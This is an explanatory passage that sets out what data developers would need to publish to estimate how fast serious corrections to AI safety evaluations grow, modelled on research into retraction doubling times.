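The doubling time for retractions required surprisingly little data: the number of papers published each year and how many of them journals later retracted. Venturini and colleagues used open data and published their code, so others can repeat the calculation. A comparable estimate for safety evaluations would need five things:

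| Data to publish | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Every safety evaluation, with a permanent identifier and release date | to count evaluations and group them by year |
| Every serious correction, with its date and reason | to measure how many evaluations were wrong and how long corrections took |
| A shared label for corrections with the same cause | to count one faulty benchmark once |
| The date the developer withdrew the model | to show when people probably stopped checking |
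| Every routine correction to the same evaluations | to detect changes in how closely people read them |

"Serious" corrections would need a fixed definition, such as corrections that withdraw a safety claim or change whether a model passes a safety threshold. Five yearly cohorts with about 50 serious corrections each would be enough for a rough estimate of the doubling time. If the corrections were independent, a measured doubling time of 3.5 years would have a 95% interval of about 2.4 to 6.2 years. The interval would be wider if corrections came in clusters.

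Retractions that cite AI mainly lack a consistent label, since the papers and dates are already public. For incidents, developers would need to publish the date of each incident, the date of its first report and the monthly hours of use. Companies may regard their hours of use as a trade secret, but they could instead publish an index of use that starts at 100, because a growth rate depends only on relative changes in use.

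Routine corrections, such as fixes to mistyped scores or wrong citations, would serve as a comparison, as errata do in research on retractions. Suppose serious corrections rise from 1% to 4% of evaluations over five years. If routine corrections stay at 10%, closer reading is unlikely to explain the rise, and either serious errors have become more common or people have become better at finding serious ones specifically. If routine corrections also quadruple, to 40%, closer reading could explain the whole increase.
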